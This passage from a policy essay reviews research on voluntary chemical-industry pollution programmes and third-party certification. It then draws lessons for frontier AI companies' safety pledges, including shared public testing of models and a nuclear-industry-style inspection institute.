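Companies still chose whether to join, which made the programme's effect harder to judge. If firms that expected trouble cutting their pollution joined to get help, their slow progress would not be the programme's fault. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by using conditions at a company's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for instance, might lead the whole company to join but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they also found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution relative to plant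 size was 7–9% higher than it would otherwise have been, more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%.

King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would help, and from 2005 the programme required third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions across 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents. One likely reason is that certifiers mainly examined management systems, so a plant could pass without reducing its emissions.

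### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers share the chemical industry's reputation problem, since one company's accident can bring regulation on all of them. Their pledges are also similar, in that companies choose their own limits, report on themselves and face no penalties. The results on certification suggest that the audits due under the White House accord may change very little if auditors only confirm that a company has a process.

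The statistical method carries over to AI much less well. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, most of which had not joined. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most of the leading American ones signed the Seoul commitments at about the same time, which leaves no good comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted this problem in other concentrated industries. The harms also differ, because a chemical plant emits something every day, while the worst AI accidents may be so rare that a careless developer goes years without one.

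AI also has no equivalent of the emissions inventory. The nearest substitute would be for AI institutes to run the same tests on every leading developer's models and publish the results by company, including companies that had signed no pledge. Researchers could then see whether signatories' models resist misuse better than other companies' models, and whether they improve after a pledge. It would still be hard to prove that the pledge caused any difference, but the evidence would no longer come mainly from the companies.

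The American nuclear industry may be a better model than the chemical industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants, and King and Lenox cite research that considers it highly successful. The institute had few members, they hardly competed, and a federal regulator could act on its findings. It twice sent the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, so they probably need a regulator even more. The European AI Office comes closest to that role today.
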